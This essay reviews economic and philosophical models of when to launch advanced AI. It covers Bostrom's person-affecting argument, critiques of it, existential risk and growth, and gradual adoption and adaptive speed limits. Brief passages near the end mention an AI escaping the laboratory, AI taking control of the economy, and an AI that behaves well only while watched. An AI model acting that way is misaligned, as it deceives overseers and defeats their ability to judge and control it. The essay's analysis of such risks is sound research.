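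Suppose faster progress brings every later stage of history a year sooner. If humanity's end has a fixed date, for example because the sun burns out, people skip a year at today's quality of life and get an extra year at the final quality. If life at the end is 20 times as good as now, the net gain is worth 19 years of life today. But progress may itself cause the end, for example through an invention that destroys whoever discovers it. Then the end also comes a year sooner, and people lose a year at today's quality without gaining one later.

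Ord does not conclude that progress is bad. He argues that its advocates rarely ask which kind of ending is more likely, and that evidence of how much life has improved so far cannot answer the question. Discounting can hide the problem, because an impatient planner may prefer to have the good years sooner even if there are fewer of them. Progress could also lengthen the future by protecting people from asteroids and supervolcanoes. Ord would welcome that argument, but notes that natural extinction risks are small and that progress seems to be adding larger ones.

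His analysis is about all progress moving together, whereas a decision about AI moves one technology, but the analysis is easy to adapt. Suppose the launch carries a 50% risk whenever it happens, and a successful launch leads to a future that is 20 times as good as today and ends on a fixed date. Launching a year earlier gives up one year at today's quality and has an even chance of adding a year worth 20, for an expected gain of nine years at today's quality. But if the future is a billion years long and hurrying raises the launch risk by even one in a billion, the expected loss is 20 such years, which more than cancels the gain.

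### Why people now alive have reason to hurry

For an individual, old age is like Ord's fixed date because it arrives at about the same time whatever AI developers do. A cure that comes a year earlier can therefore extend a person's life, but one that comes too late can't help them.

Bostrom argued in 2003 that if nobody now alive could survive long enough to enjoy a future in which humanity has settled space, each of them would lose about 40 years of life to extinction. On the person-affecting view, that would be a terrible disaster, but roughly the same size as world poverty or disease, so preventing it would not automatically come before everything else. However, he thought it overconfident to put the chance of such survival below about 1%. If living people might gain enormously long lives, someone who holds this view must weigh those people's risk of dying of old age against their risk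 of dying in a catastrophe.

Bostrom also noted in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that the person-affecting view favours speed, according to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group summary. Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* (2026) calls his latest paper "a striking evolution in his thinking", which is only partly right. He has held for over twenty years that the two views lead to different advice, but he has only now worked out in detail the one that favours speed.

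### The old, the sick and the poor

The best launch date also differs between people now alive. Bostrom observes that the old and the sick have less time to wait for better odds. By his formula, if safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, an 80-year-old with eight years left is best served by an immediate launch at any risk below 54%. Someone with 60 years left should wait until the risk falls to 13%, which takes almost 13 years from a starting risk of 50%. The true gap is wider, because the formula uses a constant death rate, which overstates how likely the young are to die while waiting.

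As in Jones's model, the poor have less to lose and more to gain. If success raises average remaining life from 40 years to 60, the risk cutoff is one in three, but it rises to two in three for someone whose life would also become twice as good. Bostrom notes that although poor countries have younger populations, people in rich countries have more years left on average, and so more time to wait.

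All this assumes that the benefits reach the poor. In Bostrom's models, every survivor gets the longer life, and he leaves aside the possibility that citizens of the leading country would gain more than others. If a launch gave a poor person only a 50% chance of the 20 extra years, and no other benefit, the cutoff would fall from 33% to 20%.

Many theories of social policy give extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off, which philosophers call prioritarianism. Since the worse off tend to gain from an early launch, this shortens the best delay. As a crude example, suppose half the population has eight years left to live and the other half has 60, the launch risk is 50%, and safety work removes 10% of it a year. The delay that maximizes everyone's total expected years of life is then 2.9 years. If each year counts double for the group with eight years left, the best delay falls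 to 1.1 years.

It is unclear whether the old are worse off, since they have fewer years ahead of them but have already had more. Bostrom rejects counting only the years someone has already had. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 unless they get a treatment that would let them live to 50. If there is only one dose, that way of counting gives the 10-year-old the stronger claim, which seems wrong. He finds it more plausible to compare total lifespans. In rich countries, if life expectancy keeps rising, the people with the shortest total lives are those now around 80, because the young will benefit from decades of medical progress. Giving priority to people with shorter lives would then favour speed again. In poor countries, where many infants die, he thinks the answer is unclear.

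### Is seventy years enough?

The view that Bostrom calls the "full cup" favours delay the most. On this view, dying before about 70 is a misfortune, but living far beyond 70 adds little. Most of the 1,400 years are therefore worth almost nothing, so a successful launch would bring much less benefit. The old have little to gain or lose. The young could lose decades that they would probably have had anyway, and they also become the worse-off group, because they have not yet had their 70 years.

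Suppose a 20-year-old can expect to live 46 of the 50 years before turning 70. On the full-cup view, a launch would justify no more than an 8% risk of catastrophe, even if success guaranteed all 50 years, unless it also made those years better. Without the full-cup view, the cutoff in Bostrom's simplest model is 97%.

Bostrom thinks the view confuses age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. MacLean (2024) makes the related point in *Longevity* that the desire to live, unlike most desires, does not fade as people get more of what they want. The hospital study is good evidence that very old people value their next year, even in poor health. It is much weaker evidence on whether the 900th year of a life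 would be worth as much as the 75th, and Bostrom's results without discounting depend on such late years.

### Would the same reasoning allow killing most people?

In a footnote, Bostrom says that the risk in his model can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies at launch. Critics respond with the case of a launch that is certain to kill 97% of people and give the other 3% a life of 1,400 years. The average is 0.03 × 1,400 = 42 years, more than the 40 expected without a launch, so the launch is worthwhile under the simple model. Yet almost everyone would call it mass murder. The critics add that a 97% chance of killing everyone is even worse for anybody who cares at all about humanity's survival, since the surviving 3% in their example could rebuild.

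Bostrom replies that he never meant to call a 97% risk acceptable, and that the simple model shows only when a launch raises life expectancy. The model ignores, for instance, how the years are distributed. He also suggests that killing people by lottery may differ morally from allowing technology to advance, even if the numbers are the same, and that a lottery leaves the survivors and the dead with extremely unequal lives.

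The first reply is fair but does not solve the problem, because the best launches in his more careful models are also dangerous. With a starting risk of 50% and safety progress of 5% a year, the best launch still carries a 32% risk. The distinction between killing and allowing deaths partly defends a government that decides against a ban, but it does little to defend a company that knows the risk and launches anyway. The complaint about inequality is an odd defence of the gamble, since extinction is more equal than the lottery only because it kills everyone.

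### People care about more than their own years

Living people want their children to be happy and humanity to continue, which a count of their own years of life leaves out. Bostrom argues that the effects of concern for family roughly cancel. A grandmother may accept a later launch of advanced AI for her grandchildren's sake, but they may want an earlier one for hers.

A calculation that considers only how living people feel about one another leaves out the wish that humanity should survive, as the mathematician Olle Häggström points out in *Full speed ahead!*, a critique of Bostrom and Amodei. He himself cares about future generations, and such a calculation ignores that concern. He also suspects that most ordinary people would refuse even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for a chance of living to 1,000. That is a guess, though a plausible one, and overriding such refusals on the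 grounds that people have misunderstood their own interests would be extreme paternalism.

Bostrom answers that a preference for the world not to end belongs in an analysis from the impersonal view. He also doubts that this preference carries much weight in practice. Governments spend far more on their present citizens than on preventing climate change or storing nuclear waste, and they often leave debts to the next generation. His critics reply that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction.

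They are right about that, and a modest concern for humanity's safety is enough to change his results. Suppose people would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy to make humanity safer. With a 50% starting risk and 10% safety progress a year, the wait grows from 9.4 years to almost 20, and the risk at launch falls from 18.6% to 6.3%. A parent who would accept a slightly shorter life to make the world safer for their children could reach this result without counting 10²³ unborn settlers.

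### A narrow premise and a memorable slogan

Critics also predicted that people would quote the paper as a general argument for acceleration and retreat to its narrow premise when challenged. Häggström accuses Bostrom of leaving himself that retreat, and says the thought of policymakers reading the paper gives him nightmares. Bostrom concedes that people could plausibly quote the paper that way, and says the same has happened to much of his other work. By 20 February 2026, Mindplex was presenting the paper as a "mathematical case for cautious acceleration".

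Bostrom describes the person-affecting view as one possible faction in a "moral parliament", in which a person who is unsure about ethics gives each theory a share of the votes. He does not endorse it as the whole of ethics. He points out that his earlier papers focused just as narrowly on the impersonal view, and that studying one theory at a time is normal in philosophy.

That defends the research well, but its presentation less well. A parliament needs to hear from the other factions before it votes, and Bostrom says that the matching analysis from the impersonal view "might never get done". The paper's title and abstract state the restriction, but readers will remember "swift to harbor, slow to berth" for longer. Anyone who uses the paper to argue for speed should state the restriction each time.

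### Who may take the gamble?

Häggström's most serious criticism of Bostrom is that he never mentions consent. Even Häggström thinks requiring every person on Earth to agree would be too much, since that would amount to a ban. He asks instead for informed consent from a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence.

The case against letting developers decide alone is strong. Binder warns that selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing to take bigger gambles than would be rational for humanity as a whole. Developers may also expect a launch to bring them profit or glory that most people exposed to the risk would not share. Earlier in 2026, Häggström feared that Amodei might go ahead without asking anyone. Amodei has since called for slower development, but that does not give the public a say in the decision.

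A majority vote would still allow 51% of people to risk the lives of the other 49%. It can also impose a delay on people who would be better off launching now. Suppose a one-year delay would remove a 10% launch risk. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country then has a 99.9% chance of surviving to a safe launch, compared with a 90% chance of surviving a launch now. An 80-year-old with a life expectancy of eight years has only an 88% chance of surviving the year, so the delay is slightly worse for them than launching now. The young greatly outnumber the very old, so they would win the vote.

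Some supporters of acceleration therefore regard a moratorium as a harm that governments would inflict on the dying, like holding a gun to a surgeon's head while the patient dies. Opponents reply that the disease, not the moratorium, kills the patients, and that nobody has a right to a cure that scientists have yet to discover. The surgeon comparison does capture a real difference between forbidding useful research and not funding it. But a government may stop an operation that endangers other people, even if the patient accepts the risk, and launching a superintelligence would endanger everyone.

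How unfair a ban is to the dying therefore depends on the size of the risk. If the launch were almost safe, a ban would sacrifice them for very little. At a risk of 10%, their claim to a chance of rescue competes with the claims of billions of people who may not want to gamble. Häggström's rule favours waiting in doubtful cases, because it requires a majority for a launch but not for a delay. The usual reason for such a default is that people can reverse a delay but not an extinction, although a delay is just as irreversible for those who die during it.

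Experimental medicine avoids much of this conflict. A dying person can agree to try a risky drug that existing AI systems helped to design, and if it fails, nobody else dies. Governments could give such patients much earlier access to new treatments while forbidding an AI launch that would put everyone at risk.

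## Does slower growth prolong exposure to other dangers?

Leopold Aschenbrenner and the economist Philip Trammell argue that people who care about humanity's whole future should often want technology to advance faster, even though they usually have the strongest reason to delay a dangerous technology. The world already has nuclear weapons and the means to engineer diseases, so if technology stopped advancing now, each further year would still bring another chance of disaster.

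### Adding up the years

Suppose the present stage of technology carries a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction and lasts 100 years. The total risk is 1 − e^(−0.001 × 100), or about 9.5%. If the stage lasts 50 years, the total risk is about 4.9%. If it lasts 1,000 years, the risk is 63%, and if it never ends, extinction is eventually certain.

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) plot the hazard over time, with the area under the curve determining the total risk. If advancing technology never brings the hazard down towards zero, the area is infinite and humanity is doomed however fast technology advances. If it does bring the hazard down towards zero, humanity is in what the astronomer Carl Sagan and others have called a "time of perils", and getting through it faster reduces the total risk.

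This holds even if the next stage is more dangerous than the present one. Faster progress brings the dangerous stage forward and shortens it, which raises the risk to people living now but lowers the total risk. In slides for a January 2025 conference, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) point out that concern for the short term can justify slowing down in this model. In the timing models of Bostrom and Binder, by contrast, concern for the long term favours waiting, because those models put most of the danger in a single launch.

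The benefit of speed is small in their own simulation. They assume today's hazard is 0.1% a year, a commonly cited figure, and find a 65% chance that humanity never destroys itself. Jumping ten years ahead in all technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. By the same arithmetic, freezing all technology for a year would lower it by less than 0.1 percentage points.

### When the danger lies in the advance itself

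Now suppose that the years between advances are safe, and that getting through the stage takes a hundred advances, each with a 0.1% chance of causing extinction. The total risk is again 9.5%, but going faster no longer reduces it, because the risk is the same whether the advances take 100 years or 50. Stopping now reduces the risk, because people avoid the danger of every advance they never make.

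Speed could also make each advance more dangerous, for instance if laboratories have less time to learn from one before attempting the next. Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the yearly hazard rise with the speed of progress raised to a power ζ. The total hazard over a given stretch of technology is then proportional to speed to the power ζ − 1. Going faster lowers the total if ζ is below 1, makes no difference if ζ is 1, and raises the total if ζ is above 1. The table shows the results for a stage that takes 100 years at the normal pace.

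| Source of the danger | Total risk over 200 years | Over 100 years | Over 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent at the stage | 18% | 9.5% | 4.9% |
| Each advance, whatever the speed | 9.5% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| Each advance, with ζ = 2 | 4.9% | 9.5% | 18% |
| Time spent, plus advances four times as dangerous as in the row above | 33% | 39% | 57% |

In the last row, total risk is lowest at 200 years. Taking 400 years would make the advances safer still, but the extra time would bring the total back up to 39%. In the abstract of the paper's later version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) write that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". The business newsletter 2PM, in *Strategy* (2026), quotes a passage from that version explaining that the rate is positive because standing still for ever is fatal as long as existing technology carries any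 risk. 2PM concludes that risk has to be outrun, but this does not follow, because the best growth rate could be positive and still lower than the present one.

The risk from AI seems to come more from developing it than from remaining at a given level of technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give building an AI "with unknown but immediate impact" as an example of a risk that comes from development. They concede that speed does not change the total risk in Jones's models of such risks, and that small changes to those models can make acceleration either safer or more dangerous. Superintelligence would also bring some state risk if people had to live with systems they could not fully control, but moving quickly to the next stage would help only if that stage were safer.

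### Why richer societies may buy more safety

Aschenbrenner (2020), in *Existential risk and growth*, offers an economic reason why the danger might eventually fall. As people grow richer, they become willing to give up more of their income for safety, so the hazard may rise at first and then fall. Economists call this pattern a Kuznets curve, and some use it to describe pollution, which often worsens as a country industrialises and falls once its people can afford to reduce it.

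The idea rests on a 2007 paper by the economists Robert Hall and Charles Jones. They showed that as people consume more, extra consumption on any given day loses value but extra days of life do not, so richer people spend a larger share of their income on staying alive. In the formula from Jones's AI model, with γ at 2, a person who values a year of life at six years of consumption would value it at 13 if their consumption doubled. They would then give up about twice as large a share of their income for the same reduction in risk.

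Jones (2016), in *Life and Growth*, applied this to an economy whose technologies both save and threaten lives. He found that the best rate of consumption growth may be well below the feasible rate. In one version, which he compares to Russian roulette, each new idea carries a small chance of disaster, and a planner with γ above 1 eventually stops developing technology altogether. The same preference for safety can therefore support a moratorium if the danger comes from new ideas.

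There is some evidence that people behave this way. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) cites the large rise in the share of spending that goes to health and the sharp rise in alternative energy research. Health spending is the weaker analogy, because the buyer gets most of the benefit. Someone who pays to prevent extinction also protects eight billion other people, each of whom has a reason to let somebody else pay.

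Growing wealth lowers the total risk only under certain conditions, one of which is that safety measures are powerful enough. In Aschenbrenner's 2019 draft, workers and scientists are split between producing consumption and safety. If safety spending reduces the hazard more strongly than consumption raises it, the risk falls even if the share spent on safety stays constant. If consumption is somewhat stronger, the risk falls only after people shift resources to safety. If consumption is much stronger and research soon runs into diminishing returns, nothing can prevent an eventual catastrophe. The similar test in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's newer model is whether the hazard would fall if people kept their consumption fixed and put all further growth into safety.

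The other condition is that γ must be above 1. The planner in the newer model then eventually makes the hazard fall in proportion to C^(1 − γ), where C is consumption. If γ is 1.5, the hazard halves each time consumption quadruples, and the yearly risks add up to a finite total. If γ is exactly 1, the hazard still falls, but too slowly for the total to stay finite. If γ is below 1, the hazard settles at a constant level. But γ above 1 is also what makes Jones's planner accept so little risk in exchange for AI-driven wealth, so someone who relies on rising wealth to bring safety can't also say that enormous wealth is worth a large risk.

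Even when both conditions hold, the hazard may take a long time to fall. In the simulation, which uses a γ of 1.5 and 2% annual growth in what people could consume, the hazard rises by about 65% over the next 25 years. After that, by the model's long-run formula, it falls by only 0.4% a year, halving about every 170 years. Actual consumption grows by 0.8% a year, because people give up a growing share of what they could consume for safety. After a century at those rates, they would consume only about 30% of what they could. The paper is explicitly not an argument against regulating dangerous technologies, since one benefit of growth in the model is that it "hastens the day when regulation is severe".

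### Research and institutions take time

In the simplest version of the model, risk depends only on how advanced technology is, so moving faster doesn't leave any safety work unfinished. But some safety measures, such as negotiating treaties and training inspectors, take time no matter how fast technology advances.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which this reverses their result. Suppose the danger is proportional to the level of technology, while safety measures, which follow a fixed timetable, divide it by the square of the time elapsed. If technology grows with the square root of time, the total risk is finite. If technology grows faster than linearly, the total risk is infinite and catastrophe becomes certain. Their first result therefore holds only if everything that affects risk speeds up together.

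For AI, the answer depends largely on how much safety research people can do in a year. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) uses Trammell and Aschenbrenner's division of risk and adds a stock of safety knowledge that grows with time and reduces every later hazard. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) uses a closely related model, in which a pause stops the risk from new advances, while the risk from existing systems continues but falls as researchers learn. In that model, a year of safety research cuts all later hazard by about 64%.

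The models start from the AI Futures Project's judgement that there is a 75% chance of catastrophe, which is a cumulative hazard of about 1.39. If a year's pause came before any of that hazard and the rest of development went ahead as planned, the hazard would fall to about 0.49 and the chance of catastrophe to 39%. The pause would do more harm than good only if holding existing systems for that year carried a risk above about 59%. However, the assumption that a year's research would leave only 0.36 of the later hazard comes from fitting the model to a judgement about risk, not from measurement. If the research removed only 1% of the later hazard, a risk of about 1.4% during the pause would cancel the gain.

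Carl Shulman, a researcher on existential risk, objects that the 2020 paper treats safety policy as one decision by the whole world, balancing consumption against danger (quoted in the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*). Real governments compete, and companies can keep the profits of a risky product while everyone shares the danger. Ord estimated that in 2020 the world spent about $100 million specifically on reducing existential risk, roughly a millionth of its output. Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that this figure probably leaves out a great deal, such as consumption that people forgo because of regulation.

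Low spending on safety does not by itself refute their model, since their simulated planner spends nothing on safety for another 25 years. They admit that this feature is unappealing and show that a different formula would start the spending earlier. Because of this feature, the model also cannot be used to judge whether present policy is too lax.

They concede that bad policy could reduce or overturn their result, but add that slowing technology would lower the total risk only if the policy failure were severe and lasting enough to outweigh a "potentially large" benefit from growth. In their own simulation, the benefit of a ten-year leap is 0.7 percentage points, so the failure would not need to be very severe to outweigh it. If AI launched ten years sooner but with two extra percentage points of risk because regulators were not ready, humanity would be worse off.

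AI could also take control of the economy, leaving people unable to insist on more caution or spend more on safety as they grow richer. Growiec and Prettner model a scenario in which AI makes the main decisions. If it does nothing about existential risk, faster growth raises the yearly chance of extinction.

In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2022) doubts the premise that the danger will fall. Many people who think the risk is high now expect it to fall sharply later, but he finds that they have seldom given good reasons. Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that good reasons have been lacking and see their model as supplying one. The model shows that the danger could fall if societies respond sensibly to growing wealth, but not that they will respond that way.

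In their conference slides, Trammell and Aschenbrenner list three assumptions needed to apply this argument to AI. AI must speed up technological progress across the board. The danger must come mainly from the state of technology, or increase not much more than proportionally with the speed of progress. And policymakers must balance consumption against safety well. Someone who accepts all three should want faster AI development, even if they care only about survival. Trammell and Aschenbrenner add that the argument has no bearing on how strictly to regulate the use of AI, or on whether to slow particular kinds of AI development.

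### What a pause on AI would do to the other dangers

Most other research would continue during a pause on frontier AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that encouraging vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may well reduce the risk of a pandemic more than speeding up or slowing down all research. An AI pause would therefore forgo the protection that more advanced AI would have provided, but it would also avoid the new dangers that such AI would have created.

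Engineered pathogens are the background danger that AI seems most able to reduce. AI could help people detect a new disease early and design a vaccine within days, but it could also help an attacker design the disease. The attacker has an advantage because a virus spreads by itself, while a vaccine has to be manufactured and delivered. During a pause, this danger could grow because biotechnology would keep getting cheaper and existing models would stay in use. But attackers would not have stronger models, and defenders could keep using the current ones.

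*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the full study behind the survey of 272 experts, suggests that risks can be reduced substantially without new capabilities. The experts put the chance of catastrophic results from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks at about 21% on current trends, and at 12% if governments and organisations took practical, cost-effective precautions. The study's threshold for catastrophe is far below extinction.

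It is less clear how AI would reduce the risk of nuclear war. The warheads would remain during a pause, and so would the yearly risk of their use. Better AI might help with verification or crisis negotiations, but it might also help one country find another's missile submarines, which would weaken deterrence. A government that expected a rival to reach superintelligence first might also attack to prevent it. An agreed pause would remove that motive while each side believed the other was complying, but a suspected violation could bring it back.

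Natural disasters add almost nothing to the case for speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that humanity's natural risk of extinction is below one in 870,000 a year, or about 0.01% over a century.

In the forum discussion *leopold aschenbrenner returns to x risk and growth*, a reader asks whether stagnation might be better, at least for a long time, if the world is now at a low level of risk with a very high peak ahead. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model implies that permanent stagnation cannot be safe, but a temporary pause could still help if it lowered the peak risk by more than the risk added by waiting. This is the same trade-off as in Binder's model. Suppose a pause would cut the risk from launching AI from 10% to 9% without changing the other dangers. If those dangers carry a risk of 0.1% a year, the pause would improve humanity's chances of survival as long as it lasted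 less than about 11 years. At 1% a year, it would have to end within about 13 months.

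## Does uncertainty about harm favour going gradually?

In the timing models, waiting helps mainly because researchers use the time to make AI safer. Waiting can also help even if AI gets no safer, provided people learn in the meantime how dangerous it is. The benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known is called option value. Whether option value favours a delay, a gradual rollout or an early trial depends on how people learn about the harm.

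### Waiting to find out

Suppose a new technology would bring benefits worth 10 in each of two periods. There is a 25% chance that it would also do damage worth 30 in each period, for a net loss of 20 per period, and adopting it can't be reversed.

Adopting the technology now brings an expected net benefit of 10 − 0.25 × 30 = 2.5 per period, or 5 over the two periods. If people instead wait one period, and research then shows for certain whether the technology is harmful, they will adopt it only if it is safe. The expected benefit is then 0.75 × 10 = 7.5. Waiting is better, even though they lose a period of use, because they never get stuck with a harmful technology.

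If people could abandon the technology, they should adopt it immediately, because they would gain 2.5 in the first period and 7.5 in the second, or 10 in total. If they could not, waiting would be better only if research were likely enough to detect harm. Suppose it detects harm with probability λ, and people adopt in the second period unless it finds any. Waiting is then worth 2.5 + 5λ, compared with 5 for adopting now, so a pause is better only if it has more than an even chance of exposing the danger.

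This example gives no reason to go gradually, because adopting in half the economy now is worth 6.25, halfway between the other two results. There is a case for gradual adoption when some uses could do more damage than others.

### Starting with the safest sectors

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which each of many sectors can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If it does, some of the sectors that switched cannot switch back. Schools, for example, might be unable to get rid of chatbots even after it became clear that students were learning less.

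In their numerical example, the chance that a disaster will ever happen starts at 20%. If one is coming, it takes 20 years to arrive on average, so each year without one is mild evidence that none is coming. After 20 such years the chance falls to about 8%, and after 40 to about 3%.

A sector should switch when

this year's gain > μ × λ × η × the loss from being stuck,

where μ is the current estimate that a disaster is coming, λ is the yearly chance that it arrives if so, and η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. At the start these are 20%, 5% and 50%, which multiply to 0.5%. A sector should therefore wait if being stuck would cost more than 200 times the yearly gain. After 40 quiet years, the multiple is about 1,200. Sectors where little can go wrong switch first, and the others follow as confidence grows.

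If the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, compared with 2% for the old one, the whole economy should have switched after about 40 years. If it improves by 3.8% a year, the switch should take almost 60 years. By the model's formula, the new technology should enter its first sectors after nine years at the 3.8% rate, instead of 18 at 2.6%, but from about year 22 it should be in fewer sectors than at the lower rate.

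The faster-growing technology calls for more caution because Acemoglu and Lensman assume that damage grows with capability. They discount the future at 4% a year, so with growth of 3.8%, damage in the distant future counts almost as much as damage now. The total discounted damage from being stuck with the technology is then about 500 times the current yearly net damage, compared with about 70 times with growth of 2.6%. Faster growth also makes a few decades' delay matter less, because most of the benefits lie further ahead.

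This result depends on whether damage grows as the technology improves. Acemoglu and Lensman show in their *Online Appendix* (2024) that if damage stays fixed, faster improvement should speed up adoption. The same is true in sectors where the damage would be smaller than the output. They argue that many feared harms from AI grow with its capability, which is plausible for cyberattacks and disinformation.

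The figures of 40 and 60 years are less reliable than the general result. In the example, the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so early adopters gain almost nothing. If it were already twice as productive and improved by 2.6% a year, then under the formula about a quarter of the economy would switch immediately and the rest within 23 years. The model also requires growth below the discount rate, so it cannot be applied to the 10% growth that Jones considers. It assumes a planner who is indifferent to risk, although risk aversion greatly changes Jones's results.

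### Why a general tax may not be enough

Left alone, firms switch too early because they bear only part of the damage. Suppose they bear half of it when the total is four times a sector's output, and a smaller share when the damage is greater. In one such case, the slower technology reaches the whole economy after about 31 years instead of 43.

Firms may also adopt the technology in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-generated disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies. A tax on all uses of the technology would delay adoption without changing who adopts first. If the most harmful sectors are also the most eager to adopt, the best such tax amounts to a ban on all uses until a set date, after which all uses are allowed.

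A separate tax for each sector would solve the problem, but the government would need detailed knowledge of the damage. A simpler policy lets the less dangerous sectors adopt the technology when they choose and bars the others from using it until a set date. Acemoglu and Lensman call this a regulatory sandbox and prove that some version of it is better than leaving firms alone whenever firms bear less than the full damage. The regulator still has to know roughly which uses are dangerous. The European Union's AI Act is based on a similar judgement, with stricter rules for uses such as critical infrastructure and law enforcement.

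Limits by sector are well suited to harms that come from use, such as bad medical advice. They do little about a superintelligence that could escape from the laboratory, because keeping it out of hospitals and schools would not stop anyone from building it.

### When only use reveals the harm

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about the danger at the same rate no matter how little they use the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and compares it with learning by doing, where people discover the harm only by using the technology.

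If people learn only by doing, waiting is a poor choice in the two-period example. After a period without the technology they know no more than before, so they can only adopt it late, for an expected gain of 2.5 instead of 5. It is better to adopt it in part of the economy and see what happens. Suppose, as in Gans's model, that the chance of discovering a harm equals the share of the economy that adopts in the first period, x. If no harm appears, everyone else adopts in the second period. The expected value is

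2.5(1 + x) + 5x(1 − x).

The first term is the value of adopting the technology in a share x of the economy now and everywhere later, whatever happens. The second is the value of the warning. There is a 25% chance that the technology is harmful and, if it is, a chance x that people discover this in time, which avoids a loss of 20(1 − x) in the rest of the economy. The total is highest, at about 5.3, when three-quarters of the economy adopts first.

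Learning by doing can even justify trying a technology that is expected to do more harm than good. If the chance of harm is 35%, the technology loses 0.5 per period on average, so nobody should adopt it if they can't learn from using it. But with learning, adopting it in just under half the economy is worth about 1 overall, because people expand its use only if no harm appears.

These shares are large only because the model makes small trials uninformative. If a trial in 5% of the economy were certain to expose any harm, it would be worth about 7.4 at the original 25% risk, almost as much as waiting for perfect research. *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans, 2024), a newspaper-style article, recommends more small-scale experiments instead of a pause, so that people find harms while they can still limit the damage.

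The table gives Gans's results for how the chance to learn changes adoption in the first period. A technology "looks worthwhile" if its benefits exceed its expected damage.

| How people discover harm | If they can reverse adoption | If they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Through use | Adopt more now | Adopt less now if it looks worthwhile; if not, adopt more, unless harm is too likely |
| In the laboratory | No change | Adopt less now if it looks worthwhile; otherwise no change |

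When people can learn about a technology's harms only in the real world, Gans's model favours holding part of the economy back, as in the example, unless they can abandon the technology. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary by Economic Policy, the journal that published this work, therefore goes too far in concluding that "there is no reason to delay" if people can learn about harms only in this way.

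Gans therefore disagrees with Acemoglu and Lensman mainly about whether research can reveal the harm before people use the technology. He thinks it often can for drugs and buildings, which behave much the same outside the laboratory as in it. He is more doubtful when the harm depends on how people respond. A new social media algorithm might seem harmless in a short test but still change behaviour once millions of people use it. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that early use might teach people something, and they name experiments in a few sectors as an important topic for future work.

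Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose that a regulator first decide whether to release an AI system immediately or test it in a limited trial, and after a trial decide whether to release or withdraw it. They find that taxing developers for the expected damage would not work as well, because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator can't see what each of them believes.

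### A speed limit that depends on the news

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both kinds of learning. In its model, a firm chooses how far to develop or deploy a technology in each period and cannot later lower that level. The technology is either good, so that society gains more at every higher level, or bad, so that society loses more. People learn which it is both by raising the level and by letting time pass. The firm may know more than the regulator, and it cares more about large gains and less about large losses than society does.

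An adaptive speed limit caps the technology's level in each period. Below the cap, the firm chooses freely and pays nothing. The cap can rise over time but not fall, and how far it rises depends on what the regulator has learned. In the two-period example, the limit might let three-quarters of the economy adopt the technology at first, then let the rest follow only if no harm has appeared.

The name is slightly misleading, because the rule limits the level a firm may reach by each date, so a firm that falls behind can catch up. If the ceilings for three years are 10, 20 and 30, a firm that does nothing for two years may jump straight to 30 in the third. The regulator can stop the jump if evidence of harm appears during it. But if a harm takes a year to appear at level 20, the regulator would not see it in time, so a cautious regulator might also want to limit the size of each jump.

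The first theorem is that an adaptive speed limit guarantees society at least as much expected benefit as any other policy could, however the firm learns and however much it likes risk. The regulator sets the limit at how far it would take the technology if it were in charge. No policy can guarantee more expected benefit than the regulator could achieve in that position, because the firm might know nothing that the regulator doesn't.

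A speed limit always achieves at least this much. If the firm goes up to the limit, it does what the regulator would have done. If it stops short of it, it must have seen bad news or want to wait for more information. Since the firm is more willing to take risks than society is, anything that makes it hold back would give society an even stronger reason to do so. A tax is less dependable, because a rate that restrains one firm may not restrain another that expects larger profits or cares less about losses.

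The second theorem is about whether the regulator would keep to the policy. Some other policies give the same guarantee at the start, such as a ceiling combined with a subsidy for reaching it. But the regulator would later want to cancel the subsidy, because it might push a firm forward even after the firm had privately seen bad news. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, if there are finitely many technology levels, only the adaptive speed limit both gives the best guarantee and never gives the regulator a reason to replace it. The policy therefore works even if the regulator can't commit to it in advance. Lobbying or an election could still change the policy, since the theorem covers only a regulator that keeps wanting what is best for society.

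Neither theorem gives a number for the ceiling, and Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where to set it, who should decide and how to monitor it. They also think the 2023 call for a six-month pause was premature, because later, more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and building them had taught people a great deal. They wrote this in June 2026, three months before OpenAI paused work on most of its capable models.

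### Dangers without warning

All these arguments for gradual adoption depend on harm becoming visible before it is too late. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, 20 years without harm lower the estimated chance of disaster from 20% to 8%, because a dangerous technology would probably have caused harm by then. But if the danger appears only above a capability that nobody has reached, the estimate should stay at 20%. An AI that behaves well only while people are watching would wrongly make people more confident that it is safe. Bostrom's model with safety tests also leaves out this possibility.

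Without learning, the two-period example gives no reason for a gradual rollout. Each extra unit of use has the same expected value as the last, so the best ceiling on use is either the whole economy from the start or zero. Going slowly could still give researchers time to make the technology safer. Koh and Sanguanmoo note that their results still hold if a harmful technology can become safe over time, as long as it is no easier to fix at a larger scale.

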